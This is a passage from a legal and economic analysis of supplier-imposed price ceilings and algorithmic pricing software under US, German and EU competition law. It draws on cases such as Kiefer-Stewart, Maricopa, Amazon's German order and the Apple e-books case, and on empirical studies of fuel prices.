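Critics disagree about whether AB 325 does too much or too little. *AB 325 and SB 763*, by Davis Polk lawyers Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith, describes it as prohibiting the same conduct as before with a lower pleading standard. Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* similarly suggests that it may not forbid anything new, since a violation requires a conspiracy or coercion. Older California law gives this view some support. In *Kolling v. Dow Jones* (1982), a state appeals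 court held that a supplier can form an unlawful combination with distributors it coerces into following its resale prices.

The overbreadth objection is nevertheless stronger for the coercion ban than for the conspiracy ban. A supplier can't tell from the text whether ending a dealer's contract is coercion, or whether the price on a sign across the street counts as competitor data. The penalties make this uncertainty expensive. Alston & Bird notes that a companion law raised the maximum criminal fine for companies to $6 million and created civil penalties of up to $1 million. Supporters can reasonably reply that a supplier can avoid most of the risk by leaving rivals' prices out of its software, but the supplier would then lose information it could use to keep its dealers competitive.

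Federal law does not prevent a state from being stricter. In *California v. ARC America* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld state laws that gave some buyers a right to damages that federal antitrust law denied them. *Khan* interpreted the Sherman Act, so it does not oblige California to judge price caps under the rule of reason. Still, the two sets of rules can conflict in practice. A wholesaler with stations in California and Nevada might need different software in each state, and a defendant that moves a California case to federal court can argue that the federal pleading standard applies there.

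Redesign is harder to answer. The American Antitrust Institute (2026) argued in comments on the RealPage settlement that software can raise prices without any private data. RealPage could recommend an arbitrary 20% increase to every landlord in a market, and landlords who expected their competitors to receive the same advice could safely raise rents by 10%. A vendor that gave two fuel wholesalers the same markup over the futures price would be using the same method. The broader California draft might have covered that vendor, but it might also have covered a single wholesaler that applied one formula to its own dealers.

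The Institute also found a gap in the data rules, because landlords may still enter information about their competitors themselves. It overstated this gap by writing that RealPage could train its models on that information. The judgment forbids such training but lets the software use the information to price the apartments of the landlord who entered it. The Institute is right that a landlord in a concentrated market could use this exception to bring competitors' plans back into the software, although landlords who exchanged those plans would risk a separate antitrust claim.

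The Department of Justice's *Response to Public Comments* (2026) reports that the government considered eight comments and kept the settlement. The settlement offers some protection against redesign of the software, because the monitor can inspect the code and the Department can seek further remedies for five years if the judgment fails to fix the problem. A statute like AB 325 provides no monitor, so someone has to discover the redesign and sue.

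Neither AB 325 nor the RealPage judgment directly regulates what a pricing agent maximises, which often determines whether a supplier's caps help customers. A wholesaler could tell its agent to maximise the stations' combined profit, give it only the wholesaler's own costs, and still satisfy every rule on competitor data. Legislators could instead require suppliers to record the agent's objective and show it to a regulator on request. The record would not prove a cap was harmful, but a regulator could learn, without first winning a lawsuit, which suppliers had programmed their agents to keep prices high.

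## Whether the cap binds one supplier's dealers or competing sellers

The three views disagree first about who has agreed with whom. Under *Khan*, courts apply the rule of reason to a ceiling that one supplier imposes on its own dealers, but competitors who agree on a ceiling still break the law per se, however low they set it. Many pricing agents will not fit neatly into either category. A supplier may compete with the dealers it caps, dealers may have asked for the cap themselves, and rival suppliers may use the same vendor to set their caps.

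### Ceilings that competitors agreed on

In *Kiefer-Stewart v. Seagram* (1951), the liquor companies Seagram and Calvert refused to supply Indiana wholesalers who would not promise to resell below set prices. Calvert had at first arranged to deliver large quantities to one wholesaler, Kiefer-Stewart, without that promise, but it cancelled, explaining that it had "to go along with Seagram". Officials of the two companies met at about that time to discuss sales to Kiefer-Stewart, and both later resumed selling, on identical terms, to other Indiana wholesalers who accepted the ceilings.

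A jury found a conspiracy. The Seventh Circuit threw out the verdict, partly because it thought maximum prices promoted competition, but the U.S. Supreme Court restored it. Justice Hugo Black wrote that agreements on maximum prices, like those on minimum prices, "cripple the freedom of traders". The sellers also tried to show that Kiefer-Stewart had joined other wholesalers in fixing minimum prices, but Black held that this would not excuse them. Each seller acting alone might have been free to refuse to deal with the wholesalers, but the two could not agree to do so. By the same reasoning, two fuel wholesalers could not defend a joint cap by showing that it broke up a cartel among their stations.

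Seagram's contracts with its wholesalers were vertical. The arrangement became horizontal because Seagram and Calvert agreed with each other to impose the same kind of contract, and *Khan* did not change the law on such agreements. In the 1951 ruling, Black thought it no defence that Seagram and Calvert belonged to the same corporate group, but the Supreme Court held in *Copperweld* (1984) that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire with each other. A company that owns two fuel brands can therefore probably use one agent to cap prices for both.

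The U.S. Supreme Court considered ceilings on doctors' fees in *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982). About 1,750 doctors, or about 70% of those in Maricopa County, belonged to a foundation that set the maximum fees they could charge patients with approved insurance plans. The foundation calculated each maximum by multiplying a service's numerical weight by a dollar figure, which for medical services was $8 in 1972 and $10 in 1974. The members voted on each new fee schedule. They could charge less than the maximum, and they could charge uninsured patients whatever they liked.

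The foundation claimed its schedule had saved patients and insurers millions of dollars. Arizona replied that the regular increases had pushed fees up. The U.S. Supreme Court assumed the foundation was right and still condemned the agreement per se, by four votes to three. Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that a common maximum rewards doctors equally whatever their skill, may discourage newcomers, and may be "a masquerade for an agreement to fix uniform prices". Both sides apparently agreed that between 85% and 95% of the county's doctors billed at or above the maximum. That figure is consistent with both claims, because it includes doctors whose higher bills the foundation cut and any who raised their fees to the maximum.

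Stevens accepted that insurers could promise complete coverage only if doctors agreed to maximum fees in advance. But he thought someone other than the doctors could set those fees, as a state agency did in a programme for foster children. He expressly left open whether an insurer may write the fee schedule itself and sign a separate contract with each doctor. That insurer would be much like a supplier that sets its dealers' price ceilings on its own. So the same $50 ceiling might be illegal per se if the doctors chose it but lawful if an insurer did.

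Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting, found this hard to justify. Seven insurers had willingly adopted the doctors' schedule, and insurers have as much reason as patients to want low fees. If they would have accepted the same figures anyway, patients gained nothing from the ruling. Stevens answered that the doctors had substantial market power, so competing insurers probably had little more bargaining power than patients would. Stevens's answer is the better one for price caps because it depends on what the person choosing the figure stands to gain. Doctors earn more under a high maximum, while a low one lets an insurer pay less and a supplier with a fixed wholesale price sell more.

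### A supplier that competes with its dealers

A fuel wholesaler with its own stations gains from a dealer's sales but also competes with the dealer for customers. In *United States v. McKesson & Robbins* (1956), the U.S. Supreme Court treated this kind of supplier as a competitor. McKesson, the country's largest drug wholesaler, also made its own brand of drugs and agreed on resale prices with independent wholesalers that competed with its wholesale business. Federal law then exempted some resale price agreements from the Sherman Act, but not agreements between firms "in competition with each other", and the Court held that the exemption did not cover McKesson's agreements.

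McKesson's agreements fixed prices instead of capping them, and Congress has since repealed the exemption, so the case is weak support for treating a modern cap as horizontal. The Fifth Circuit's 2026 ruling on water supply weighs against doing so, because it treated possible rivals as supplier and customer. The economic reason for concern remains, though. Suppose the wholesaler buys fuel at $2.60 a gallon, sells it to a dealer at $2.90 and caps the pump price at $3.00. If running the station costs the dealer 15 cents a gallon, it loses 5 cents on each one. The wholesaler's own station across the road, with the same running costs, earns 25 cents at the same price. If the dealer closes, the wholesaler wins its customers and no longer has to hold its price to $3.00.

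Posner argued that suppliers do not squeeze their dealers because they would lose them, but that risk deters a supplier much less when it expects to win the dealer's customers itself. US law gives the dealer little protection from such a squeeze. In *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009), the Supreme Court rejected a monopolisation claim based on a high wholesale price and a low retail price, where the supplier had no antitrust duty to deal with its rivals and its retail price was not predatory. The dealer could still challenge the cap under the rule of reason, but would have to show harm to competition as well as to itself.

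### Germany's order against Amazon

On 5 February 2026, Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, prohibited Amazon from capping the prices of independent sellers on its German marketplace. The case concerned software that capped the prices of Amazon's competitors, but it did not concern a supplier's control of resale prices, because the sellers own their goods and pay Amazon a commission. It was also a case about abuse of a dominant position, so the authority did not need to find an agreement.

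Amazon's system uses algorithms, statistical models and machine learning to calculate changing price caps from current and past offers on Amazon and prices at outside shops. According to Linklaters' *Amazon's price control scheme prohibited*, the caps worked through three mechanisms.

| What Amazon called the price | What triggered the sanction | What happened to the offer |
|---|---|---|
| A pricing error | The price was far above Amazon's cap | Amazon removed it from the marketplace |
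| Too high | The price was above Amazon's cap | It lost the Buy Box |
| Not competitive | The price, including shipping, was above the lowest price at an outside shop | It lost the Buy Box, and Amazon suggested a competitive price |

The Buy Box is the prominent panel on a product page through which most sales take place. The Bundeskartellamt (2025) added in its preliminary assessment that Amazon could also push offers down the search results and exclude them from advertising. If no seller met the caps, a product might have no Buy Box. A seller whose offer stayed on the site could charge more than the cap, but only by giving up most of its sales. Posner similarly treated Khan's lease as a price cap because Khan could charge more but could not keep the extra money.

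More than 200,000 independent sellers account for about 60% of trade on the site, and Amazon's own retail business for the rest, according to PPC Land (2026). Andreas Mundt, the authority's president, said that because Amazon competes directly with these sellers, it may influence their prices only in the most exceptional cases, such as excessive pricing. The authority feared that Amazon could use the caps to control the price level across its marketplace. It also found that strict caps often left sellers unable to cover their costs and tended to drive out small and medium-sized firms.

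For example, suppose a seller pays €30 for a kettle and €8 to store and ship it. With a commission of about 15%, which is common according to Wolters Kluwer's *A Bee in the Bundeskartellamt's Bonnet*, the seller has to charge about €44.71 to break even. If an outside shop sells the kettle for €42 including delivery, the seller can keep its price and lose the Buy Box, or match the shop and lose €2.30 on each kettle. Amazon's retail business pays no commission to another company, so with the same costs it would earn €4 at €42. If Amazon cut the commission to 9%, the seller could match the price and make 22 cents. Mundt similarly said that Amazon could get lower prices by reducing its fees.

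The authority also thought the caps could keep prices up elsewhere. If the outside shop cuts its price to €39 and Amazon's system soon holds every seller on the marketplace to €39, the shop gains few customers and has less reason to cut its price again. A cap that lowers prices for Amazon's customers today could therefore weaken price competition.

The Wolters Kluwer article disputes that the order will help consumers, because Amazon may now have to feature offers priced higher than elsewhere. It also puts the share of products sold at a loss on the German marketplace at 20%, and attributes those losses to clearance sales, low launch prices and mistakes. That makes a seller's losses weaker evidence that a cap is unfair. But the article does not address the authority's better argument about consumers, which concerns how a shop outside Amazon would react to having its discounts matched.

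Amazon may still cap prices in exceptional cases, particularly when a seller's price is unlawfully excessive. Even then, it may not take away the Buy Box because of price alone, and must also consider factors such as stock and delivery speed. It may not remove the Buy Box from a product merely because it finds every seller's price unsatisfactory. Its terms must explain how the mechanism works, how often the caps change and what the sanctions are. Amazon must also send each seller it sanctions a notice identifying the product, the time, the seller's price and the threshold that price exceeded. PPC Land reports that Amazon had three months to propose a solution and nine months to comply.

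The authority also ordered Amazon to hand over about €59 million as disgorgement, which takes away the gain from unlawful conduct, rather than as a fine, which would punish it. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Told to Drop Price Policy, Pay $70 Million in Germany* (2026) describes the sum as Amazon's estimated gain from the practice, but PPC Land reports that it covers only part of the gain and that the authority may demand more. Under rules Germany revised in 2023, the authority may presume that an offender gained at least 1% of its relevant domestic turnover. The amount is therefore poor evidence of how much Amazon gained from the caps.

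Amazon replied that its sellers "freely and independently set their own prices" and that, like any other retailer, it does not want to promote uncompetitive prices. It also objected that the authority had used a special German law that applies to only a handful of companies. That law gives the authority extra powers over firms of "paramount significance" for competition across markets, a status the Bundesgerichtshof upheld for Amazon (*Federal Court of Justice confirms Amazon's paramount significance for competition across markets*, 2024). The authority also relied on the ordinary German and EU rules against abuse of dominance.

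The order is not final. Germany's Federal Court of Justice will hear the case on 26 January 2027, according to *BGH verhandelt über Preiskontrollen bei Amazon* (Schebitz, 2026).

A US court could not simply adopt the authority's reasoning. Under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a plaintiff would have to identify an agreement and persuade the court to treat it as horizontal, even though Amazon also supplies the sellers with a service. The authority did not have to answer that question because abuse law covers what a dominant firm does on its own. The case is more useful as a warning about incentives, and it suggests that a US court applying the rule of reason should ask whether the supplier's own outlets could operate under the ceilings it imposes on its dealers.

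### Dealers who ask for the cap

Suppose ten competing stations want their wholesaler to run a pricing agent. An owner may have an innocent reason to ask, such as saving time checking rivals' signs. If each station makes its own request, there are only ten vertical agreements. Under Kennedy's opinion in *Leegin*, a court would look harder at a restraint that retailers started, but it would still apply the rule of reason.

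If the stations meet and jointly ask for a cap, they have an agreement among competitors, and the wholesaler's software does the job that the foundation did in *Maricopa*. A joint request is suspicious in itself, because a cap that lowers prices normally shrinks a dealer's markup. But it can have a good explanation, since one station that overcharges travellers may damage the reputation of every station with the same sign.

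Software can also make it harder to see a joint decision. Suppose the wholesaler's agent calculates the ceilings by adding a markup to the wholesale price, and the wholesaler lets a council of dealers choose that markup. A vote to raise it from 20 cents to 25 would closely resemble the Arizona doctors' vote to raise their dollar figure. If each owner typed a preferred markup into the system, and the agent used it only for that owner's station, there would be no joint decision. An agent that averages all ten entries and uses the result for everyone falls between these cases. The owners would then have a common markup without ever meeting, and a court would need to know whether they understood how the agent produced it.

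*Meyer v. Kalanick*, a suit over Uber's fare algorithm, raised the question of when sellers who join a pricing system one by one are acting jointly. Spencer Meyer, a passenger, alleged that drivers had conspired through Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive, to charge the algorithm's fares, including the higher "surge" fares at busy times. In 2016, Judge Rakoff found this plausible. Giving up the right to offer discounts would be against a driver's interest if other drivers could still undercut him, but not if he knew they had all given up the same right. Kalanick's lawyers argued that drivers had an ordinary reason to join, because the app found them passengers and handled payment. Rakoff accepted that these were benefits, but did not think they ruled out a conspiracy at that stage.

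The lawyers' argument would be stronger for a supplier's dealers. A gas station accepts its wholesaler's terms because it needs fuel, and would probably accept them even if nearby stations didn't. Uber's drivers arguably needed the app just as much, which is one reason to be cautious about Rakoff's ruling.

No court decided whether Meyer was right about the drivers. Uber joined the case, and in 2017 a federal appeals court held that Meyer had accepted its terms, including an arbitration clause, when he registered. The arbitrator ruled for Uber in 2020. Meyer asked Rakoff to set the award aside because the arbitrator had said he would need bodyguards if he ruled against Uber. Rakoff took the remark as a joke and confirmed the award.

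### Rival suppliers with one vendor

Posner's safeguard for capped dealers, that they can switch suppliers, works only if suppliers make different offers.

Suppose two wholesalers each buy fuel at $2.60 a gallon and sell it to stations at $2.90, and a station needs 15 cents a gallon to cover its running costs. The first wholesaler lowers its cap from $3.10 to $3.02, which leaves the station only 12 cents. If the second wholesaler sets its own caps, it can offer $3.07, which leaves 17 cents, and the station switches. If the station sells 4,000 gallons a day, the first wholesaler loses $1,200 a day in wholesale profit. The prospect of that loss should have stopped it from cutting the cap so far.

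Now suppose that both wholesalers let the same vendor's software set their caps, and that the vendor designed it to maximise their combined profit. Moving the station from one wholesaler to the other adds nothing to that profit, so offering the station a better cap would not serve the software's objective. The station faces a $3.02 cap at both. The two wholesalers have in effect become a monopsonist, the one kind of supplier that Posner thought could squeeze its dealers without losing them. A dealer who wants to charge less has the same problem if the software also keeps both wholesale prices high.

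This safeguard can survive when two wholesalers use the same vendor. A third wholesaler that sets its own caps could win the station, unless a long supply contract prevents the station from switching. And if the vendor runs a separate copy of the software for each client, using that client's data to maximize its profit, the second wholesaler's copy should calculate that a better cap would win more stations. A court therefore can't tell whether dealers can switch to a better cap just from knowing that their suppliers share a vendor.

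A weak safeguard also does not prove an agreement between the suppliers. The evidence against Calvert was unusually good because the company gave up a large sale and named its competitor as the reason. A plaintiff today would need comparable evidence, such as a message in which a wholesaler told a good customer that it could not raise the customer's cap because the vendor's other clients would object. If the wholesalers did agree, *Kiefer-Stewart* would apply even if motorists paid less, as they might until some of the squeezed stations closed.

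On 22 June 2026, California drivers sued the operators of several large chains, alleging that they coordinated pump prices through software from Kalibrate, a fuel-pricing company which serves competing fuel retailers. Stempel's *BP, Marathon, 7-Eleven, Walmart sued for allegedly using AI* also lists Circle K and Albertsons as defendants. The drivers claim that the software uses data from competing stations, in violation of the Cartwright Act and AB 325. According to the complaint, quoted by Athrappully (2026), the software "connects directly to gas stations' pumps and signs". The San Mateo Daily Journal reports that the drivers also accuse Kalibrate of warning clients of a "downward spiral" to discourage them from undercutting competitors.

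These are allegations in an early-stage case, *Casciani v. Knowledge Support Systems*, about prices that retailers charge at their own stations, not caps that a supplier imposes on dealers. According to the Daily Journal, the complaint alleges that the defendants' share is more than 1,700 stations, about 10% of the state's total. That share would be a serious obstacle if the drivers had to show market power across California. Their case would be stronger if they defined local markets, where a few chains may own most of the stations near a highway exit, or proved an agreement among the retailers, which would bring in the per se rule.

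The alleged warning about a downward spiral matters more than the software's connection to the pumps. A wholesaler can connect its agent to a pump to enforce an ordinary cap, but it would have little use for a warning against low prices if it wanted its dealers to sell more fuel. Advice not to start a price war can also make sense for a single station whose competitors match every cut, so the drivers would still have to show that the retailers understood they were all acting on it.

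### The facts that sort an agent

A court or regulator could classify most pricing agents by finding out who chose the ceilings, what each firm knew when it joined, and what the agent maximises.

| What to find out | Suggests a vertical cap | Suggests an agreement among competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the ceiling, or the formula behind it | The supplier, acting alone | Dealers who voted on it, or rival suppliers who settled it together |
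| Why each firm joined | It would have gained even if its competitors had stayed out | Somebody assured it that its competitors were joining too |
| What the agent maximises | One supplier's profit | The combined profit of competing dealers or suppliers |

The last row is evidence but not proof. A supplier that takes a percentage of the pump price might have its agent maximise its dealers' combined profit without their knowledge. The dealers would then have agreed to nothing among themselves, and the cap would remain vertical despite its purpose. Likewise, two wholesalers might not know that their vendor was maximising their combined profit. Hovenkamp's view is that each seller's promise to the same vendor can be enough. That would cover the wholesalers if they had promised to charge the vendor's prices, but a promise to impose its ceilings commits them to less.

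Whether a supplier runs its own outlets does not settle the classification either, at least under the Fifth Circuit's approach. It does affect how closely a court should examine a vertical cap. The court should ask whether those outlets keep to the ceilings the supplier sets for its dealers, whether they could cover their costs if they paid the dealers' wholesale price, and whether the supplier raised its own prices after a dealer closed.

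Much of this information is in supply contracts, the agent's settings and the messages that firms exchanged when they signed up, and these sources may conflict. A vendor might keep two wholesalers' data apart and maximise each one's profit separately, so the software looks entirely vertical, while its sales staff promise each wholesaler that the other will stop competing for stations. In that case the classification should rest on the messages, because an agreement between the wholesalers would be illegal per se even if the software never carried it out.

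## Whether a ceiling becomes the price everyone charges

Even when one supplier caps its own dealers' prices and there is no other agreement, the three camps disagree about how the cap affects prices. A true ceiling leaves every dealer free to charge less. Defenders of the 1997 standard expect competing dealers to do so, while critics expect them to charge the maximum.

A ceiling can raise prices in two ways. Dealers may treat it as a focal price, a visible number that sellers settle on without an agreement. Or the supplier may arrange margins, fees or penalties so that a dealer gains nothing by charging less, which in effect makes the maximum a fixed price. Most of the evidence comes from credit cards, gasoline and e-books between the 1980s and about 2010. It concerns human sellers, so applying it to pricing agents is an extrapolation.

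### When the dealers already compete

In the earlier example of a double markup, a cap lowered the price because the dealer had no competitors. Now suppose two identical dealers compete for the same customers, who buy 100 − P units a day at a price of P. The supplier's cost is still $20 a unit, and it sells to both dealers at $50. The dealers undercut each other until both charge $50, and together they sell 50 units a day. A $60 ceiling changes nothing while they compete, but suppose the supplier's agent gets both to charge $60.

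| | Dealers compete | Both dealers charge the $60 ceiling | Supplier raises its wholesale price instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesale price | $50 | $50 | $60 |
| Retail price | $50 | $60 | $60 |
| Units sold | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Supplier's profit | $1,500 | $1,200 | $1,600 |
| Dealers' combined profit | $0 | $400 | $0 |
| Customers' gain | $1,250 | $800 | $800 |

The dealers gain $400, but the supplier loses $300 because it sells ten fewer units. It comes out ahead only if it can take back more than $300 of the dealers' gain. A supplier that owns the dealers' premises could do that by raising the rent. Others could charge a franchise fee or a fee for the pricing software.

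The last column shows that the supplier can more easily raise its wholesale price to $60, which earns it $1,600 without any agent. A supplier that can freely choose its wholesale price therefore has no reason to want competing dealers to keep their prices at a ceiling, which is a strong point for the defenders.

The point does not apply when the supplier cannot raise its wholesale price. A rival supplier might offer the dealers the same product at $55, or a long contract might tie the wholesale price to a published index. A ceiling can overcome the rival's offer, because dealers who keep $10 a unit do not want to switch. But it does not stop the rival's own dealers from charging $55 and taking the customers, so it works only if those dealers also keep their prices high. The risk is therefore greatest where most suppliers in a market use similar ceilings, or where one brand is so strong that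 the others follow its prices.

Suppliers that want to coordinate also have a reason to do it through retail prices, which are easier to check than prices in contracts. The European Commission (2022) notes in its guidelines on agreements between suppliers and distributors that fixed resale prices can help suppliers collude by making it easier to see when one of them cuts its price. It adds that strong or well-organised dealers may push a supplier into fixing resale prices above the competitive level. A supplier in that position might accept the $300 loss to keep its dealers.

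### A number to settle on

At the $60 ceiling, each dealer sells 20 units and earns $200 a day. If one cuts its price to $59, it earns $369 a day until the other matches the cut, and then each earns $184.50. As with the ten stations capped at $3.30, a dealer that expects a quick match will leave its price alone. Economists call this tacit collusion, meaning that sellers keep prices up without an agreement. The dealers could also keep the price at $55 or $58 this way, so they first have to arrive at the same figure. They cannot legally discuss it, but a ceiling that both can see gives them a figure to use.

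The best-known test uses credit cards in the 1980s, when many US states capped the interest rate that issuers could charge. Suppose the cap is 18%, and under normal competition one bank would charge 16% and another 20%. If both charge 18%, the ceiling has restrained the second bank and may have given the first a number to collude on, but an observer sees only that both charge 18%. Knittel and Stango (2003), in *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion*, built a statistical model to tell these cases apart. Well over half of the issuers in their sample matched their ceiling, according to their 2001 working paper, and a statistically significant share did so even though they would have charged less under normal competition. Such collusion was common in the early 1980s but had become harder to sustain by the end of the decade, as a national market replaced the separate state ones.

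A state ceiling covers every lender in the state, yet its influence on rates declined once out-of-state lenders could compete for the same customers. A fuel wholesaler's ceiling covers only its own stations, so competition from other brands should weaken its influence in the same way.

In a newer study, *The impact of price ceiling regulation*, Gatsios, Genakos and Papadokonstantaki (2026) used daily prices from isolated gasoline markets with few sellers, where they could observe rather than infer which stations the ceiling bound. Those stations cut their prices, as the law required. The others raised theirs, though by very different amounts. Among these, stations in conditions that favour collusion raised prices faster, ended up closer to the ceiling and differed less from one another in price. The study covers only the short run, but it shows that a single ceiling can help some customers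 and hurt others at the same time.

Knowledge Problem's *When Price Ceilings Become Price Targets*, a blog post, describes a weaker study of eight cities in eastern Canada between 1999 and 2007. The study compared cities in the Atlantic provinces, which had adopted ceilings on gasoline prices, with cities in Ontario and Quebec. Ceilings were associated with higher prices, but the researchers acknowledged that they could not confirm collusion without data on individual firms.

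*Price ceilings as focal points* (2009), by contrast, reports laboratory experiments in which a ceiling did not help participants collude. *Collusion through price ceilings* (2011) describes a second attempt, with market conditions chosen to make a focal effect as likely as possible. Participants still colluded no more often with a ceiling than without one, and they mostly charged what a seller would charge if it considered only the current round. These results are a serious problem for the theory, because an experimenter knows every participant's costs and need not infer whether a ceiling binds. But laboratory sellers deal with each other for only an hour or two, whereas gas stations face the same competitors for years.

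Field evidence also shows that sellers can take a long time to learn to coordinate. *Learning to Coordinate* (2019) uses fifteen years of prices from every gas station in one city. Over about three years, the dominant companies experimented with prices and led increases until the market had focal points that softened competition and raised margins. This happened without a legal ceiling, so banning ceilings would not prevent it. A supplier's ceiling might shorten the process by giving sellers a focal point on the first day.

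### Suggested fuel prices in the Netherlands

Suggested prices are a closer match for a supplier's cap, because the supplier chooses them. Dutch oil companies publish one for each fuel, and dealers may charge more or less. The companies say the suggestions are meant to help dealers follow the wholesale market. Faber and Janssen (2008), in *On the Effects of Suggested Prices in Gasoline Markets*, asked whether they had any other effect.

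They collected daily prices from over 3,600 of the country's roughly 4,300 stations between May 2006 and July 2008, using fuel-card records that a car-leasing company put online. They compared these with the suggested prices of the five largest oil companies and with the wholesale price on the Rotterdam spot market two days earlier. In simplified form, their equation for a station's price is:

P = β × S + γ × (A − S) + a constant for each station

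Here S is the spot price and A is the average price that the other oil companies suggested. If the suggestions only passed on changes in wholesale costs, γ would be zero. For dealer-owned stations selling ordinary gasoline, γ was 0.72 on the same day and 0.78 in the long run. So when the average suggested price rose by one cent and the spot price did not change, these stations raised their prices by about three quarters of a cent. Stations that carried none of the five brands reacted just as strongly.

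A dealer might also react to a new suggested price because its own purchase price follows the suggested price. Faber and Janssen had no data on what dealers paid, so they used delivery schedules. Stations received fuel at most about three times a week, so no more than 43% of them should have bought fuel at a new price on any given day. On 290 days, a company changed its suggested price to a level it had not used in the previous week. More than 60% of its stations changed their prices on 213 of those days, and fewer than 43% did on only 18.

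This test assumes that an owner sets the price by what the fuel already in the tank cost. An owner who thinks about the cost of the next truckload would change the price at once. If the wholesale price also follows the suggested price, as it did in Khan's lease, that owner is only passing on a cost. Faber and Janssen's evidence is therefore stronger on whether stations followed the suggestions than on why they did. In the version published in 2019, they still conclude that the suggestions coordinate prices by carrying information unrelated to costs.

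Most of these dealers charged less than the suggested price but kept the discount almost constant, so their prices moved with the suggestion. If a station always charges five cents below its cap, for example, its customers pay more every time the cap goes up. A court that looked only for stations charging exactly the ceiling would miss this pattern.

### Margins that make a discount pointless

A focal price depends on what dealers expect of one another, while a disguised fixed price holds regardless of those expectations because the dealer's own contract makes a lower price unprofitable.

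In the example, suppose the contract still describes $60 as a maximum, but the supplier charges $58 instead of $50 and pays back $8 on every unit that a dealer sells at exactly $60. A dealer that charges $60 still earns $10 on each of its 20 units, or $200 a day. If it cuts its price to $59, it loses the rebate and earns $1 on each of 41 units, or $41 a day, even if the other dealer never responds.

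Norwegian oil companies used a more elaborate version. Foros and Steen (2011) reconstructed it in *Vertical control and price cycles in gasoline retailing* from price data, company faxes and interviews with 35 station managers. Four companies held about 95% of the market. Each set a recommended price that worked as a ceiling, and sold fuel to its dealers at a wholesale price not far below it. When local competition pushed pump prices down, the company gave its dealers "price support", which guaranteed them a somewhat smaller margin at the lower price. Around noon every Monday, all four companies withdrew the support for a few hours. Three of them posted their recommended prices online. Esso did not, and Foros and Steen learned of its similar scheme from anonymous dealers.

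Suppose the recommended price is 11 kroner a litre and the wholesale price is 10.20, and competition has pushed the pump price down to 10 by Sunday. With support, the station earns perhaps 0.70 on each litre. Once the support ends, it loses 0.20 a litre at 10 and earns 0.80 at 11. At 10.50 it would earn 0.30, so it would have to sell almost three times as much fuel to earn as much as it would at the ceiling of 11.

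The stations reacted as one would expect given these incentives. Foros and Steen asked every station in Oslo for its price at 8 am and 2 pm on three Mondays in April 2008. Morning prices varied widely, but by the afternoon almost every station was at the recommended price. Of 47 afternoon prices at Statoil stations, 42 were exactly 0.06 kroner above Statoil's recommendation, matching its allowance for transport costs. The companies had sent their instructions overnight, before any could see what the others would charge.

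The weekly price jump moved to Mondays after Easter 2004. The average gross margin then rose by 13.5%, or by more than 20% after Foros and Steen adjusted for costs, the weekly pattern and the general trend. They had no comparison market without the scheme, so something else may explain part of the increase. Motorists also learned to buy on Sundays and early on Mondays, so the average across all days overstates what many of them paid. The pattern lasted, and *The Effects of a Day Off from Retail Price Competition* (Foros, Nguyen and Steen, 2017) describes the same industry-wide Monday increase to recommended prices that the companies published in advance.

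Norway's competition authority confirmed the Monday pattern but found no hard evidence of open collusion. It suggested that the companies charged more on weekdays because business drivers cannot wait for a cheaper day. Foros and Steen objected that this explanation does not fit some regions with few sellers, where the price stayed at the recommended level all week. They could not tell whether the companies had talked to one another, colluded tacitly or followed a leader.

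The Norwegian scheme also shows how a supplier can recover the dealers' gain. In the example above, the supplier had to take back three quarters of its dealers' new margin. In Norway, the dealer's margin on a Monday was only 10% to 20% higher than with price support, so the companies kept most of the increase. An ordinary increase in the wholesale price would have sent dealers or motorists to a competitor, but that did not happen when all four companies raised prices within the same few hours.

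### Apple's price tiers

In the Apple e-books case, five large publishers wanted to end Amazon's practice of selling new e-books for $9.99. Before the iPad went on sale in 2010, Apple offered them contracts that let each publisher set retail prices, up to a maximum for each price tier, and gave Apple a 30% commission. In July 2013, Judge Denise Cote ruled that Apple had conspired with the publishers and that some e-books had gone from $9.99 to $12.99 or $14.99 as a result, according to infoDOCKET's *Judge Says Apple Conspired to Raise Prices on E-Books* (2013).

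According to the US Department of Justice's *United States' Post-Trial Memorandum* (2013), the publishers set prices at the caps for over 90% of the new-release e-books they sold through Apple. This figure resembles the 90% acceptance rate in the Atlantic City hotel case and is just as ambiguous. A publisher that wanted to charge $16 would also have stopped at a $12.99 cap, so the figure alone does not show that the cap served as a focal price.

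The price increase came from five competing publishers taking control of retail prices together, not from the caps. The tiers saved them from having to settle a price for each book. Another clause required the publishers to match, in Apple's store, the lowest price at which any other retailer sold the same book. If Amazon had kept selling a book for $9.99, the publisher would have received 70% of that from Apple, or $6.99, instead of $9.09 from a price of $12.99. In another trial document, the US Department of Justice argued that the clause committed the publishers to taking over pricing at other retailers too.

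Apple was a retailer that capped its suppliers' prices, not a supplier that capped its dealers' prices. The case is still relevant because Apple had its own reason to limit prices, and the limit became the going rate anyway. Proof that a supplier chose a cap to keep prices down therefore does not show what effect the cap had once competing sellers received it.

### The European rule

Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2022/720* (2022), a supplier may set a maximum resale price unless pressure or incentives from the supplier or distributor turn it into a fixed or minimum price. The regulation exempts most agreements between suppliers and distributors from the EU's ban on restrictive agreements, as long as neither side has more than 30% of its market. An agreement loses the whole exemption if it contains a "hardcore restriction", such as a fixed or minimum resale price.

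The European Commission's guidelines give two examples of how a supplier can turn a maximum price into a fixed one. It can pay a dealer's promotional costs only if the dealer does not depart from the maximum price, or threaten to stop deliveries to a dealer that does. Fixing the dealer's margin or requiring the dealer to stay within a price range also counts as indirectly fixing the price. A pricing agent that let stations charge anything between $3.20 and $3.30 would therefore break the rule, but one that set only the upper limit would not. A supplier that sells through a genuine agent and bears the commercial risk itself, as at many commission sites, may normally set the price.

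Competition authorities have acted against fuel suppliers on similar grounds. Foros and Steen report that in 2003 Ireland's authority stopped Statoil from supporting its dealers' margins on condition that they followed its suggested price. In 2009, Denmark's authority made oil companies give up price support that limited independent dealers' control over their prices.

The guidelines treat focal prices more leniently. Below the 30% threshold, the exemption covers a maximum price even if every dealer charges it. Above the threshold, the Commission looks at the supplier's market position, because it reasons that dealers find it hard to depart from the price an important supplier seems to prefer. It weighs that risk against benefits such as avoiding a double markup. But in 2004 none of the four Norwegian companies had more than 27% of its market. A threshold applied to each supplier separately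 can miss the case in which several medium-sized suppliers use the same kind of ceiling. The earlier example suggests that this case is the most dangerous. The Commission can withdraw the exemption from such parallel agreements, but only after it detects them.

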